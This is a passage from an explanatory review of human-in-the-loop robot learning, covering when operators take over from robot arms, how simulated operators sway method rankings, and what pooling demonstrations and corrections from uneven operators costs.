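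These averages probably exaggerate how bad the corrections were. When the best action would finish the task in two steps, an action that adds four steps has a ratio of 3, so small mistakes near the goal raise the average a lot. Corrections also start from awkward states that demonstrations mostly avoid, where the person has less time to think and the reference values may be less accurate.

A second measure scores each whole correction by dividing the number of steps it brought the arm closer to success by the correction's length. A 20-step correction that brings the arm 10 steps closer scores 0.5, and the reference policy would score about 1. Of the human corrections, 83.0% scored below 1, and 30.1% scored below 0 because they left the arm further from success than when the person took over. Some of these people may have been backing away to try a different grasp, which could be sensible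 for a person even if the reference policy had a faster option.

The person's action had a higher value than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. The final trained policies also preferred different actions from the ones people had chosen. The researchers think this is partly because the tasks have several solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or the right, and a person can't tell which one the policy is learning.

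A policy that imitates every correction closely would also copy these mistakes. The team's method imitates corrections only weakly. It gives a small bonus reward for the steps a person controlled, which encourages the robot to explore where the person steered it. A separate value estimate keeps the bonus from spreading back to the steps before the takeover, when the robot was getting into trouble. RLIF uses the same log in nearly the opposite way, by penalizing the step before the takeover and giving no reward for the correction.

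A real two-armed robot using the new method put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 trials. A method that combined reinforcement learning with imitation of the corrections never completed the task. The difference supports treating corrections as rough guidance, although the researchers trained each method only once on this task, by their count of takeovers.

### How simulated operators change the results

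Training robots with real people is slow, so researchers often test new methods with a program that simulates the operator. The program needs a rule for when to take over, and this rule can determine which learning method looks best.

Luo and colleagues tested RLIF with two such rules. The simulated operator described earlier judged the robot's actions with a reference value function, and a second operator took over at random. The table gives scores averaged across three levels of operator skill, on tasks of turning a pen in a robot hand and making simulated legs walk or hop. For HG-DAgger, the non-random operator took over when its action differed enough from the robot's, and the random one was in control 85% of the time.

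| Task | RLIF, operator judges actions | HG-DAgger, operator judges actions | RLIF, random operator | HG-DAgger, random operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 77.8 | 54.0 | 35.1 | 37.7 |
| Walking | 103.8 | 36.8 | 67.1 | 67.4 |
| Hopping | 108.5 | 48.7 | 90.9 | 51.3 |

RLIF wins easily on all three tasks if the operator chooses when to take over by judging the robot's actions. Its lead disappears on two of them when takeovers are random. That makes sense because RLIF learns from the timing of takeovers, and random timing contains no information about the robot's mistakes.

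Luo and colleagues also varied the operator's judgment and skill separately on the walking task. An operator with poor walking skills but a good value function trained a policy that scored 102.9, while one with excellent skills but a poor value function produced a score of 78.9, with very large variation between runs. So for this method, recognizing trouble matters more than being able to fix it. The researchers acknowledge that their simulated operator may not represent real people. They also tested RLIF with a human operator, and a real arm learned to insert a peg with a 100% success rate after six rounds, or about 20 minutes.

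Korkmaz and Bıyık's model also accounts for what the operator expects the robot to do and how much effort it takes to step in. The researchers set the effort term $c$ separately for each task, from 3 for a lunar lander to 150 for pressing a button, because the scale of the model's calculations varies by task. In the simulations, they chose it to keep takeovers below 30%. The term therefore doesn't measure how reluctant people are to step in.

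The researchers tested the model with ten participants, who first watched a robot arm make three attempts to fit an octagonal block through a hole so that they could learn what it could do. In one part of the study, they then supervised five rounds of two attempts each, without being told how often to step in. They took over about 30% to 40% of the time. The model predicted their takeovers better than a neural network trained on the earlier rounds, and better than always predicting no takeover.

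Those standards are fairly easy to beat, and the Washington team did not include this model in its comparison. Korkmaz and Bıyık also point out that their model uses only the current situation, while people may wait to see whether the robot recovers. In most of the experiments the inputs included the three previous time steps, but that is still a short history compared with the nine steps in the progress model.

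The Washington team tested whether simulated operators lead to the same conclusions as real ones. Four people trained six learning methods on two tasks, and the team ranked the methods by final success rate. The team then repeated the exercise with simulated operators that gave similarly imperfect corrections but used different rules for when to take over.

The progress-based operator produced the same ranking as the people. The action-based operator made HG-DAgger look better than it did with people, and the random operator favored HIL, a reinforcement learning method that adds corrections to its training data. A researcher who tested only with the action-based operator might therefore have chosen a method that works worse with real users.

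The perfect match is less conclusive than it sounds. HIL and RLIF both failed to learn within the time allowed when people supervised them, so which of them came last may have been mostly chance. If they were adjacent in the ranking, swapping them would have lowered the correlation from 1.0 to 0.94. Two of the six methods were also versions of the team's own method. RLIF failed here but succeeded at peg insertion, which suggests that rankings obtained with real people also depend on the task and the operators.

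The ranking also depends on the quality of the corrections. In another simulation, HG-DAgger was competitive when the operator always completed the task after taking over, but fell behind when the operator was less skilled.

### Late corrections to a smooth movement

A robot can also fail without getting stuck. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, analyzed 3,585 corrections by 120 people supervising a real arm on the task described earlier, putting colored shapes into matching holes. When the arm was going to fail, it usually moved steadily toward the wrong hole or a spot beside the right one.

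Many people waited until the arm had almost finished. Early corrections made up only 6.5% of the data, too few for the researchers to analyze separately. Wang and colleagues reported more exact figures in an earlier paper on this task, for movements that didn't disguise where the arm was going. On average, people corrected the more competent robot with 14% to 16% of its planned path left, and the less competent one with 4% to 5% left. On a 50 cm path, that would be about 7 to 8 cm compared with 2 to 2.5 cm.

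Participants in this experiment lost little by waiting to step in. The mistake happened only when the arm released the shape, and the researchers had told participants that they would earn more for each successful trial, however late the correction came. If the arm had been going to hit something halfway along its path, most of these participants would have stepped in too late to prevent it.

To find out what people were reacting to, researchers in the 2026 study trained a model to predict corrections from seven features of the arm's movement, including its distance from the goal, how directly it was heading there, how steady its direction was and how efficient its path had been. The model predicted corrections better than one that used efficiency alone. Removing distance to the goal improved its predictions for corrections in the first 70%, 80% or 90% of the movement, while removing how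 directly the arm was heading to the goal made them worse at 80% and 90%. The researchers conclude that people pay more attention to whether the robot is moving as they expect than to how far it is from the goal.

This result is compatible with the progress model. Progress depends on how quickly the arm's distance to its goal is shrinking, not on the distance itself, and an arm that heads straight for its goal is making progress. The feature test is also indirect, because removing an input can improve a model's predictions if the model was using it badly, even if people do pay attention to it.

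### Smooth movement toward harm

If people mainly respond to a lack of progress, they may not stop a robot that is moving quickly and smoothly toward something harmful. Suppose an arm is carrying a can to a bin and will knock over a mug on the way. The value function in *Q-OIL* rewards only the can's arrival, so the value keeps rising as the arm approaches the mug, and the progress model predicts few takeovers. If the operator behaved like the model, the log would contain no correction, and a method that treats uncorrected steps as acceptable would teach the robot to repeat the route.

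This is an inference, because the study included no such hazard, and its design gives reasons to doubt that people would behave this way. According to the study, participants stepped in when they judged that the robot was unsuccessful or making "insufficient progress". If the researchers suggested this rule when they introduced the task, some takeovers after lost progress may only show that people followed it. Nothing physical was at risk in the simulation, so participants had little to fear except a failed attempt. The value function measures only how close the robot is to completing the task, so it couldn't have shown a response to other dangers.

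The fitted model also describes an average person. The researchers used one window and one threshold for all participants and tasks so that it could be applied to new tasks. Everyone made less progress before takeovers than at other times, but their thresholds could still have differed, and someone unusually alert to collisions would not stand out. The 39% of takeovers that the model missed could include some that people made because they saw trouble coming.

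The progress model can detect a mistake even when the arm moves quickly and smoothly. If the arm quickly carries the can away from the bin, the value drops and the model may predict a takeover. The model fails to detect harm only when the harm happens on the way to success or isn't part of the task's definition of failure. In the experiment with the colored shapes, people corrected most of the planned failures even though the arm kept moving, because they could see that it was heading for the wrong place.

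People also step in when they know that a failure would have serious consequences. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) had a robot clear three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Participants could let the robot pick up each object or take it themselves. Some stopped the robot from moving the glass because they were afraid the glass would break, although the robot could handle it and had not stalled.

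The researchers modeled this choice with the points that participants stood to gain or lose. If a person believes that the robot will succeed with probability $b$, the chance that they let it continue is

$$\Pr(\text{no takeover})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b\,r_S+(1-b)\,r_F)}}$$

Here $r_S$ is the reward if the robot succeeds and $r_F$ the reward if it fails. These were 3 and −9 for the glass, 2 and −4 for the can, and 1 and 0 for a bottle. If someone thinks the robot has a 60% chance of success with every object, the model predicts that they will take over 86% of the time for the glass, 60% for the can and 35% for a bottle, even if the robot moves identically in all three cases.

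Takeovers also became less common as people's trust in the robot grew. In an online experiment with 201 people, participants took over 31% less often at the glass when the robot moved the bottles first than when it started with the glass. In a test with a real robot and 20 people, the reduction was 71%. An operator's corrections can therefore depend on the order of the robot's tasks, even if the risk of moving each object stays the same.

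The table-clearing experiment is good evidence that people don't need to see a stall before they take over. But Chen and colleagues told participants the penalty for each object in advance and had them decide about one object at a time. An operator supervising the arm with the can would have to notice the mug unprompted and realize that the arm was going to hit it in time to steer away.

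## What mixing demonstrations from uneven operators costs

Operators differ in how they move a robot as well as in when they take over. One reaches straight for an object, while another hesitates, misses and tries again. Pooling, or training one policy on data from several operators, mixes these styles in one dataset. The most precise measurements of how this affects a policy use demonstrations, which contain no takeovers. These measurements are therefore evidence about inconsistent style, but not direct evidence about the effect of different takeover thresholds.

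### Four operators and two tasks

*The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings from robomimic, a public collection of datasets and learning methods that accompanied *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021). For each task, six people steered a simulated arm remotely and recorded 50 demonstrations each. Robomimic labels two operators Better (experienced), two Okay (adequate) and two Worse (inexperienced). Guo and colleagues used the Better and Worse operators' demonstrations of two tasks. In Square, the arm places a square nut on a rod, and in Can, it moves a can from a large bin to a smaller one.

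On Square, the Worse operators' demonstrations lasted 1.93 times as long on average as the Better operators'. The Worse operators also had to grasp the nut more than once in 19 of their 100 demonstrations, compared with 2 of 100 for the Better operators.

The researchers trained 768 policies on Square and 216 on Can, using between 10 and 100 demonstrations per policy and varying the share that came from the Worse operators. They repeated the main combinations up to 24 times with different random choices of demonstrations. Each policy made 100 attempts of up to 200 seconds. The researchers recorded the time of each success, so they could later apply any shorter time limit without retraining.

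### The data multiple and the excess

The *data multiple* is how many times as many demonstrations a dataset needs as an all-Better dataset to reach the same success rate. To estimate it, the researchers fitted a line for each share $p$ of Worse demonstrations:

$$\ln\frac{S}{1-S}=c_p+\beta\ln N$$

Here $S$ is the success rate and $N$ the number of demonstrations. All the lines have the same slope $\beta$, so the horizontal distance between two of them is the same at every success rate. That distance gives the data multiple $k(p)$:

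$$\ln k(p)=\frac{c_0-c_p}{\beta}$$

On Square, with robomimic's usual limit of 25 seconds, the all-Worse dataset has a multiple of 1.55. About 62 Worse demonstrations are therefore as useful as 40 Better ones, so each Worse demonstration is worth $1/1.55$, or 0.65, of a Better one.

If every demonstration kept its value in a mixed dataset, the multiple would follow from simple addition. Guo and colleagues call this the *additive prediction*:

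$$\frac{1}{k_{\text{add}}(p)}=(1-p)+\frac{p}{k(1)}$$

For a dataset that is half Better and half Worse, the right-hand side is $0.5+0.5/1.55=0.82$, so the predicted multiple is 1.22. The mixed dataset needed 13% more demonstrations than predicted (with a 95% interval of 6% to 21% across training runs). This percentage is the *excess*. To match 40 Better demonstrations, a half-and-half dataset needs about 55 demonstrations, rather than the predicted 49.

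Adding Worse demonstrations to an existing Better dataset still helped at all four sizes the researchers compared, but less than the additive prediction implies. Adding 40 Worse demonstrations to 40 Better ones helped as much as adding about 18 Better ones, rather than the predicted 26. Worse demonstrations also take longer to record, so adding them is cheaper than recording more Better ones only if the Worse operators earn less than about a quarter of the Better operators' hourly pay.

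### More time closes the gap but not the excess

The table shows the data multiples under longer time limits. The predicted values for the half-and-half dataset follow from the all-Worse multiple in the same row.

| Time limit | Square, all Worse | Square, half and half (predicted) | Square, half and half (measured) | Can, all Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 s | 1.55 | 1.22 | 1.37 | 1.88 |
| 40 s | 1.30 | 1.13 | 1.28 | 1.72 |
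| 100 s | 1.11 | 1.05 | 1.19 | 1.61 |
| 200 s | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.18 | 1.58 |

On Square, the groups differed mostly in speed. With 100 demonstrations, all-Worse policies succeeded in 35% of attempts within 25 seconds and 52% within 100 seconds, while all-Better policies rose only from 55% to 57%. On Can, a longer time limit removed only about a quarter of the gap, so policies trained on Worse demonstrations were slower and also failed more often.

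The excess, by contrast, stayed between 13% and 14% on Square at every time limit from 20 to 200 seconds, so slowness can't explain it. On Can it was 9%, with an interval that barely excluded zero. A smaller test with a different type of policy also pointed to an excess, but its interval included zero.

With enough time, the mixed dataset even did worse than the all-Worse one. At 100 demonstrations and a 100-second limit, half-and-half policies succeeded in 47% of attempts, compared with 52% for all-Worse policies. The additive prediction rules this out, because it always puts a mixture between its two components. But the reversal is not a general rule. With only 24 demonstrations the two datasets were about equal, and under the 25-second limit the mixed one was, if anything, slightly ahead.

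### Pooling two good operators

Mixing also lowered success rates when both operators were good. Policies trained on 40 demonstrations from a single Better operator had success log-odds 0.60 higher than policies trained on 20 demonstrations from each of two Better operators. If the pooled policy succeeded in 25% of attempts, the single-operator policy would succeed in 38%. Pooled training needed roughly 40% more demonstrations to reach the same success rate as training on an average single Better operator.

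The all-Better dataset used as the standard already contains two people's styles, and so does the all-Worse one. The 13% excess therefore reflects only the additional harm from combining all four people's demonstrations. The total harm compared with using a single good operator is probably much larger.

Guo and colleagues also trained policies on pairs of one Better and one Worse operator. The results ranged from 32% more demonstrations than the group averages predicted to 21% fewer. Much of this spread probably comes from differences between the two Worse operators. Matching one demonstration from an average Better operator took about 2.5 from one of them and 1.4 from the other. (One of the Okay operators needed 1.6, so the labels are only a rough guide to individuals.) When the researchers used each operator's own value and allowed for the loss from pooling the two Better operators, none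 of the four pairs clearly differed from the prediction. Pairing a good operator with a weak one may therefore lose about as much as pairing two good ones, though the intervals are wide enough to hide a moderate difference.

All of these intervals describe variation between training runs, not between people. The experiment had four operators, and four others could easily produce a different excess. It also covered two simulated tasks, and the policies received exact object positions instead of camera images.

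### Habits that policies inherit

A policy trained on slow, hesitant demonstrations becomes slow and hesitant. Guo and colleagues compared successes on Square in which the nut stayed in a single grasp. From grasp to success, the Worse operators took 1.74 times as long as the Better ones, and policies trained on their data took 1.95 times as long. With 100 demonstrations, policies trained only on Worse data grasped more than once in 27% of attempts, and those trained only on Better data did so in 9%. Policies trained on half of each did so in 22%, closer to the rate for Worse data.

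Real robots learn such habits too. The Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026), in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ to move blocks with two arms. Each of four versions learned from 100 demonstrations, of which 0%, 20%, 50% or 80% contained pauses and detours. From the cleanest dataset to the most contaminated, the wrist's average path grew by 21.5 cm in the demonstrations and by 19.4 cm in the trained policy's runs, so the policy reproduced about 90% of the extra distance. It reproduced only 45% of the extra jerk, which is how abruptly the acceleration changes, so it smoothed the movement but still followed the detour. Runs took 29% longer as a result.

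The team blames much of this wasted motion on equipment. If the video lags, for instance, an operator overshoots, waits for the picture to catch up, and then corrects. A habit in the data can therefore come from the controls as much as from the operator. The experiment used one task and one type of policy, so the 90% may not hold for others.

Some extra movement in demonstrations helps the trained policy. In another test, the team placed a block outside the robot's initial view and had operators pick it up with the nearer hand. When the operators already knew where the block was and reached directly for it, the trained policies chose the correct arm in 50% to 53% of 30 trials, no better than chance, and completed the whole task in 33% to 40%. When the operators first made the robot lean over and look, the policy chose the correct arm every time and completed the task in 60% of trials. The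 operators who skipped the search relied on a cue that the robot's cameras had not recorded.

A developer who kept only the shortest demonstrations would discard these searches along with the detours. Pooling demonstrations from operators who search with those from operators who reach from memory could cause a related problem, because the policy would also learn from examples of choosing an arm without looking. This is an inference, since the team trained a separate policy on each kind of demonstration rather than pooling them.

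The harm from an inexperienced operator also depends on the task. Hausdörfer, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Where it Matters*, trained the same type of policy on successful demonstrations by either an experienced operator or a novice. When stacking LEGO bricks, the policy trained on the experienced operator's data succeeded in 60% of 50 trials, and the one trained on the novice's data in 22%. When putting a box on a tightly packed shelf, the success rates were 38% and 34%. The novice's demonstrations were only slightly longer on average (27 seconds, against 24), but their duration varied more and the novice often did the task in different ways, so even one person's data can contain a mixture of styles.

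### Why the whole is worth less than its parts

Guo and colleagues tested whether oversampling of long demonstrations explains the excess. Robomimic's training program picks short sequences from anywhere in the data, so it draws more of them from long demonstrations. When half the demonstrations in a dataset are Worse, they supply 66% of these sequences. Using that share for the Worse group in the additive prediction reduces the excess at 25 seconds from 13% to 6%, which suggests that oversampling might account for about half of it.

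But retraining did not support this explanation. The researchers trained 576 more policies, half of them with a program that picked every demonstration equally often. The excess at 25 seconds was 14% with equal picking and 15% without it. The comparison is not precise enough to exclude a modest effect of sampling, but sampling clearly isn't the main cause. A lack of training isn't the main cause either, since doubling the training time made the excess slightly larger.

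Differences in speed are a plausible cause, but the experiment did not test them directly. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, argue that operators' differing speeds confuse a policy because its training data pairs the same scene with short movements from one person and long ones from another. They trained a small model to predict the usual speed for a given scene, then stretched or compressed each training sequence in time to match, leaving the path unchanged. Average scores on four real tasks rose from 0.46 to 0.53, about the same gain as using 2.5 times as much data in the first stage of training.

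Guo and colleagues consider their excess consistent with this explanation, and their data on individual operators partly support it. Policies trained on one Better operator's demonstrations typically finished in 7.6 seconds and those trained on the other's in 11.2, while the two Worse operators' policies were almost equally slow (18.5 and 18.8 seconds). Pooling harmed performance more within the Better group than within the Worse group, as we would expect if differences in speed are responsible. But pairing a Better operator with a Worse one was not clearly more harmful, even though their speeds differ much more than those of the two Better operators. Differences in speed are probably only part of the explanation. Shi and colleagues' result doesn't settle the question either, because evening out speeds also removes variation within one person's demonstrations, and they did not compare one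 operator with several.

Operators may also choose different routes. If one goes around an obstacle on the left and another on the right, a policy that averages their actions will drive into it. The policies on Square could represent several possible actions at once, so they didn't have to average. They might still have begun a movement in one operator's style and finished it in another's, but nobody has shown that this happened.

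The Maniformer team observed something similar in its detour experiment. Its policy plans a short stretch of movement, carries it out, and then plans the next. With 20% detour data, the velocity mismatch where two stretches met rose from 36% to 58% of the earlier velocity. The team conjectures that the pauses and corrections paired the same state with a wider range of actions, which made successive plans less consistent.

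### The case for variety

Variety between operators can also make a policy more robust. If everyone approaches an object in the same way, the demonstrations cover only a narrow range of states, and even a small drift takes the policy outside it. In *TRIP-Bag* (Myers, Yamsani and colleagues, 2026), ten novices cracked open a toy egg with two robot arms in the same setting, and each brought the arms together in a distinct region. The researchers call this variety valuable, but they did not compare policies trained on one person with policies trained on all ten.

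Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Entropy*, tested how much variety is useful. They lined up the recorded paths so that all of them ended at the same point and had the same scale, then measured how much their shapes differed:

$$H_G=\ln d_{\text{eff}}+\ln\sum_j\lambda_j$$

Each $\lambda_j$ measures how much the shapes vary in one independent way, and $d_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of those ways. A dataset scores high if its paths differ a lot and in many ways.

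In simulation, success often rose with moderate variety and fell with too much. Three people then recorded demonstrations on a real arm, 100 at each of five levels of variety. An intermediate level worked best for stacking cubes. For the easier tasks of opening a drawer and putting a toy panda in a basket, more variety only made results worse. More variety also only worsened results for $\pi_{0.5}$, probably because that model had already learned many ways of moving from its earlier training.

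The most useful amount of variety shrank as the number of demonstrations grew. This may be related to the reversal on Square, where the mixed dataset fell behind the all-Worse one at 100 demonstrations but not at 24. But the two experiments measure different things. The shape measure does not include speed, and Luo, Liu and colleagues did not separate differences between the three people from differences within each person's recordings.

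An operator's skill may matter less when a program expands a few demonstrations into a large dataset, as the system in *MimicGen* (2023) does. When it started from 10 demonstrations by one of robomimic's Okay or Worse operators, the resulting data trained similarly good policies, with success rates that differed by 0 to 14 percentage points. Each dataset came from one person's demonstrations, so the result shows that a weak operator's data can be useful, but not that different operators' styles mix well.

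Developers can also try to make operators' styles more compatible while they record. In *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022) showed new operators how well their demonstrations fitted an existing policy. Five guided demonstrations raised the policy's success rate by up to 25 percentage points. In *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation*, Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues (2026) instead gave operators feedback after each attempt on jerky movements, stalls and repeated corrections. In a pilot with three novices, the one who received the feedback improved fastest. This is encouraging, but that person could easily have learned faster anyway. Either approach might also remove variety that a policy trained on little data still needs. If Shi and colleagues are right that speed causes most of the harm, guidance that evened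 out speed and hesitation but let people choose their own routes would avoid some of that loss.

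## Combining corrections from many operators and robots

Pooling demonstrations mixes people's ways of moving, which makes the policy somewhat worse. Pooling corrections also mixes their opinions about which states need correcting. Suppose operators A and B from the glass example split 100 approaches to the edge of the table. A supervises 70 and takes over 12 cm from the edge, while B supervises 30 and takes over at 4 cm.

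### Two thresholds in one dataset

Training on the corrections alone combines the two operators' coverage. The data contain 70 corrections from A that begin at 12 cm and 30 from B that begin at 4 cm, where A's caution leaves a gap. No correction begins at 8 cm, but the policy can reasonably interpolate, since the right response at both 4 cm and 12 cm is to pull the glass back.

Many methods also imitate the steps that nobody corrected, on the assumption that they were good enough. With two operators, this assumption produces contradictory examples. The table shows how many arise as a glass moves toward the edge.

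| Distance from the edge | Examples of pulling back | Examples of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| 12 cm | 70 (from A) | 30 (from B) |
| 8 cm | 0 | 30 (from B) |
| 4 cm | 30 (from B) | 0 |

At 12 cm, a policy that averages its examples would pull back at only 40% of normal speed, if both movements are equally fast. A policy that picks one of the two responses would continue about 30% of the time. Between 12 cm and 4 cm, it has only examples of continuing, so whether it still pulled back would depend on B's 30 corrections. Discarding the last two seconds before each takeover, as Sirius does, would remove the conflict only if the glass moved from 12 cm to 4 cm within those two seconds.

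The counts also depend on what the policy can sense. B's corrections carry the glass back through the 8 cm point. A single still image doesn't show which way the glass is moving, so a policy with only that input would have 30 examples of pulling back at 8 cm as well as 30 of continuing.

A developer might try to settle the matter by averaging the takeover points:

$$0.7\times 12+0.3\times 4=9.6\text{ cm}$$

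Neither operator ever took over at the average distance of 9.6 cm. If A and B swapped shares, the average would fall to 6.4 cm, although neither had changed their mind. Kelly and colleagues set their limit on doubt by averaging only the last quarter of the takeovers, a rule that would be even more sensitive to the work schedule. Applied to these distances, it would give 4 cm if B supervised the last 30 approaches and 12 cm if A supervised the last 70.

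The same conflict would affect a failure detector trained on the moments before takeovers, like the one in Sirius-Fleet. In its training data, 12 cm would count as dangerous in A's runs and normal in B's. In *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023), Liu, Dass and colleagues trained an earlier detector of this kind with only one person per task, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

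Pooling does help determine whether A's takeovers were needed, which A's log alone can't show. B's approaches show that the arm doesn't stop by itself between 12 cm and 4 cm. If A's approaches were similar, the arm would have kept moving toward the edge in those too.

### Corrections from up to 16 robots

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University and the companies AgiBot and Infinigence AI, describes training with as many as 96 robots, but the human corrections came from at most 16 robots in any one run. For each of five tasks, the researchers trained a policy on demonstrations, then improved it with a multi-robot version of HG-DAgger, in which several two-armed robots ran a shared policy. The table shows how often the resulting policies succeeded in 120 trials on two other robots that had supplied no training data.

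| Task | Demonstrations only | Corrections from 1 robot | 4 robots | 8 robots | 16 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 35.8% | 85.8% | 90.8% | 98.3% | – |
| Folding clothes | 65.0% | 76.7% | 80.8% | 85.8% | – |
| Charging a phone | 15.8% | 0.8% | 59.2% | 59.2% | – |
| Assembling a stool | 63.3% | 1.7% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 63.3% |
| Packaging a phone | 1.7% | 1.7% | 32.5% | 65.0% | 67.5% |

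The policy lost nearly all its ability to assemble a stool after training on corrections from a single robot. The researchers suggest that it may have overfitted to one robot's environment and one operator's behavior. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because adding robots also changed the workplaces and the people involved. It also added data, since each robot collected for the same length of time.

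Some evidence suggests that the robots and their surroundings matter a lot. In a later run with 96 robots and no takeovers, two robots succeeded in most of their attempts, while two others failed in most of theirs. Differences that large could make a policy trained on one robot fail on another, even if the operator's corrections were excellent.

Stool assembly fell from 96 successes to 76 at 16 robots. That drop is too large to be explained by chance in the test trials, though a second training run might have gone differently. The researchers mention people's limited capacity to monitor and correct many robots, and changes in the data, as possible reasons why the gains stopped. Combining the corrections from all the fleet sizes brought stool assembly back to 81.7% and raised phone packaging to 79.2%, so the corrections from the larger fleet were probably not harmful in themselves.

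The researchers also filtered out hesitant actions around each takeover. The policy learns from one-second sequences of 30 actions, and a sequence counts only if the operator supplied all of them. The filter then skips the first $K$ starting points in every correction, to avoid hesitation and abrupt movements as control changes hands. Unless the run ends first, a correction of $n$ steps therefore yields

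$$\max(0,\;n-29-K)$$

training examples. If $K$ were 10, a two-second correction would yield 21 examples and a 1.3-second correction would yield none.

The study doesn't compare training with and without this filter. The filter probably removes some clumsy steering, but it also removes the actions closest to the state that alarmed the operator. For someone like B, who takes over at the last moment, those actions could save the glass. The filter also makes the same cut for everyone, so it removes useful actions from a quick operator's data and leaves some hesitation in a slow operator's data.

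Two other choices affect which operators' corrections the robot learns from. The system stores only successful runs, so a correction that comes too late to rescue the task never enters the data. In each training batch, it also ignores the examples that the policy currently fits worst. The researchers added this step after finding that 5% to 10% of examples had unusually large errors. They caution that a large error doesn't mean the human action was wrong. With pooled data, the worst-fitting examples could come from an operator who supervised few runs or corrected a rare hazard.

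The 96-robot result comes from a different method, which imitates the robots' own successful runs and concentrates on situations like those that preceded failures. People labeled each run as a success or failure and reset the scene, but made no corrections. Success at phone packaging rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. This is strong evidence that learning from a large fleet works, but it isn't evidence for pooling takeovers from many operators.

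### Four users in four rooms

*RoboPocket* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets people correct a policy without running a robot. The user holds a gripper with a phone attached, and the phone shows the path the policy would take through the scene. If the path looks wrong, the user records a better one by moving the gripper. The user still decides which situations deserve a correction, even without taking control from a robot.

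The team first trained a policy to sort colored blocks using 100 demonstrations, 25 from each of four rooms. Four users then each made 12 corrections in their own rooms. On a scale from 0 to 1, the policy's score rose from 0.42 to 0.82 in one room and from 0.52 to 0.81 in room 4. The team also tried using corrections only from room 4.

| Training data | Score in room 4 | Score in the other rooms |
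|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| With 12 corrections from room 4 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| With 48 corrections from room 4 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| With 12 corrections from each room | 0.81 | 0.93 |

Most of the improvement in the other rooms didn't require corrections from those rooms. Taking all 48 corrections from room 4 raised the other rooms' score by 0.21, compared with 0.27 for spreading them across the rooms, a difference of about half a point on the task's nine-point scale. In room 4, adding 36 corrections from elsewhere to the 12 local ones left the score at 0.81, so other people's corrections neither helped nor visibly hurt.

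The small advantage of spreading the corrections could come from the variety of rooms or the variety of people, because each user worked in a different room. If each user had made three corrections in every room, the same total of 48 could have separated the two effects. In a separate user study, newcomers' data covered a similar range of states to experienced collectors' data. But Fang and colleagues did not compare policies trained on the two groups' corrections, and they say the study can't isolate the effect of experience.

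What users could see when choosing corrections may matter as much as who they were. In a towel-folding task, an expert watched videos of the robot's failures and chose which corrections to record. With those corrections, the policy's score fell from 0.73 to 0.50. With corrections from people who could see the current policy's planned path, the score reached 0.88.

### When more operators catch more hazards

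Adding operators doesn't necessarily reduce the number of missed hazards. Suppose A misses 20% of hazards and B misses 10%. If A supervises 70% of the runs and B the rest, together they miss

$$0.7\times 0.20+0.3\times 0.10=17\%$$

The combined miss rate is a weighted average of A's and B's miss rates, so it is higher than B's alone. Dividing the runs can still improve coverage, because B can correct the robot at hazards that A never recognizes. A hazard that neither operator recognizes gets no corrections, however they divide the runs.

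If both operators watch every run and either can take over, they miss a hazard only when both fail to respond. Let $h_A$ and $h_B$ be their miss rates and $\rho$ the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss is

$$h_Ah_B+\rho\sqrt{h_A(1-h_A)\,h_B(1-h_B)}$$

If the errors are independent, $\rho$ is 0 and the pair misses 2% of hazards. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the pair misses 8%, which is only slightly better than the 10% that B misses alone.

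Operators who watch the same video, have the same training or expect the same failures will probably miss many of the same things. In the tunnel experiment, everyone had to spot the wrong turn on the same map, so their chances of noticing it were probably not independent. If each person had an independent 10% chance, at least one of ten would notice it 65% of the time, but that figure would be lower if they tended to miss it together.

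Comparing two operators' records can't reliably reveal the hazards that both missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many appear in both catches. The same method could estimate the total number of hazards from the number that A flagged, the number that B flagged and the number that both flagged:

$$\hat N=\frac{n_A\,n_B}{n_{AB}}$$

Suppose there are 100 hazards, of which A flags 80 and B flags 90. If their errors are independent, both flag about 72, and the formula correctly gives 100. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both flag 78 and both miss the same 8, but the formula gives only 92.3. A and B flagged 92 different hazards between them, so their shared blind spots make it look as if they missed almost nothing.

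Having both operators watch live would also change which situations the data covers. A would take over at 12 cm every time, so the glass would never reach 4 cm and the data would include none of B's corrections. Unneeded takeovers would also become more common. If each operator independently took over in 10% of the runs that needed no help, 19% of those runs would have at least one takeover.

A developer could avoid this by having B supervise the robot and A review the recordings afterwards. The data would then contain B's corrections from 4 cm, and A's marks at 12 cm would show which uncorrected steps the robot shouldn't imitate. This is an inference from the example, and the arrangement would make sense only where a late takeover can't hurt anyone.

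### Written rules for taking over

Developers can also give operators instructions to try to make their thresholds more alike. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which introduced HIL-SERL, calls takeovers crucial when the robot is stuck or heading for an unrecoverable or undesirable state. It advises operators to take over often at first and less often as the policy improves, making specific corrections and otherwise letting the robot explore.

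The paper also advises against repeatedly making long corrections that end in success. These can make the value function too optimistic and training unstable, presumably because the success depended on the operator's skill, which the policy doesn't yet have. The advice about specific corrections comes from the researchers' experience, not from a comparison of different instructions.

*ConRFT* (2025) lists collisions, excessive force, damage and getting stuck as reasons for an operator to take over from the robot. *SHaRe-RL* (2025) recommends short, specific corrections and lets operators deliberately cause rare failures so that the policy learns to recover from them. This could add data from states that a cautious operator would otherwise never let the robot reach.

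A and B could follow most of these rules without changing their behavior. A may consider a glass 12 cm from the edge to be in an undesirable state, while B considers it fine until it is 4 cm away. A rule would have to specify a distance or include examples near the boundary to make their judgments agree.

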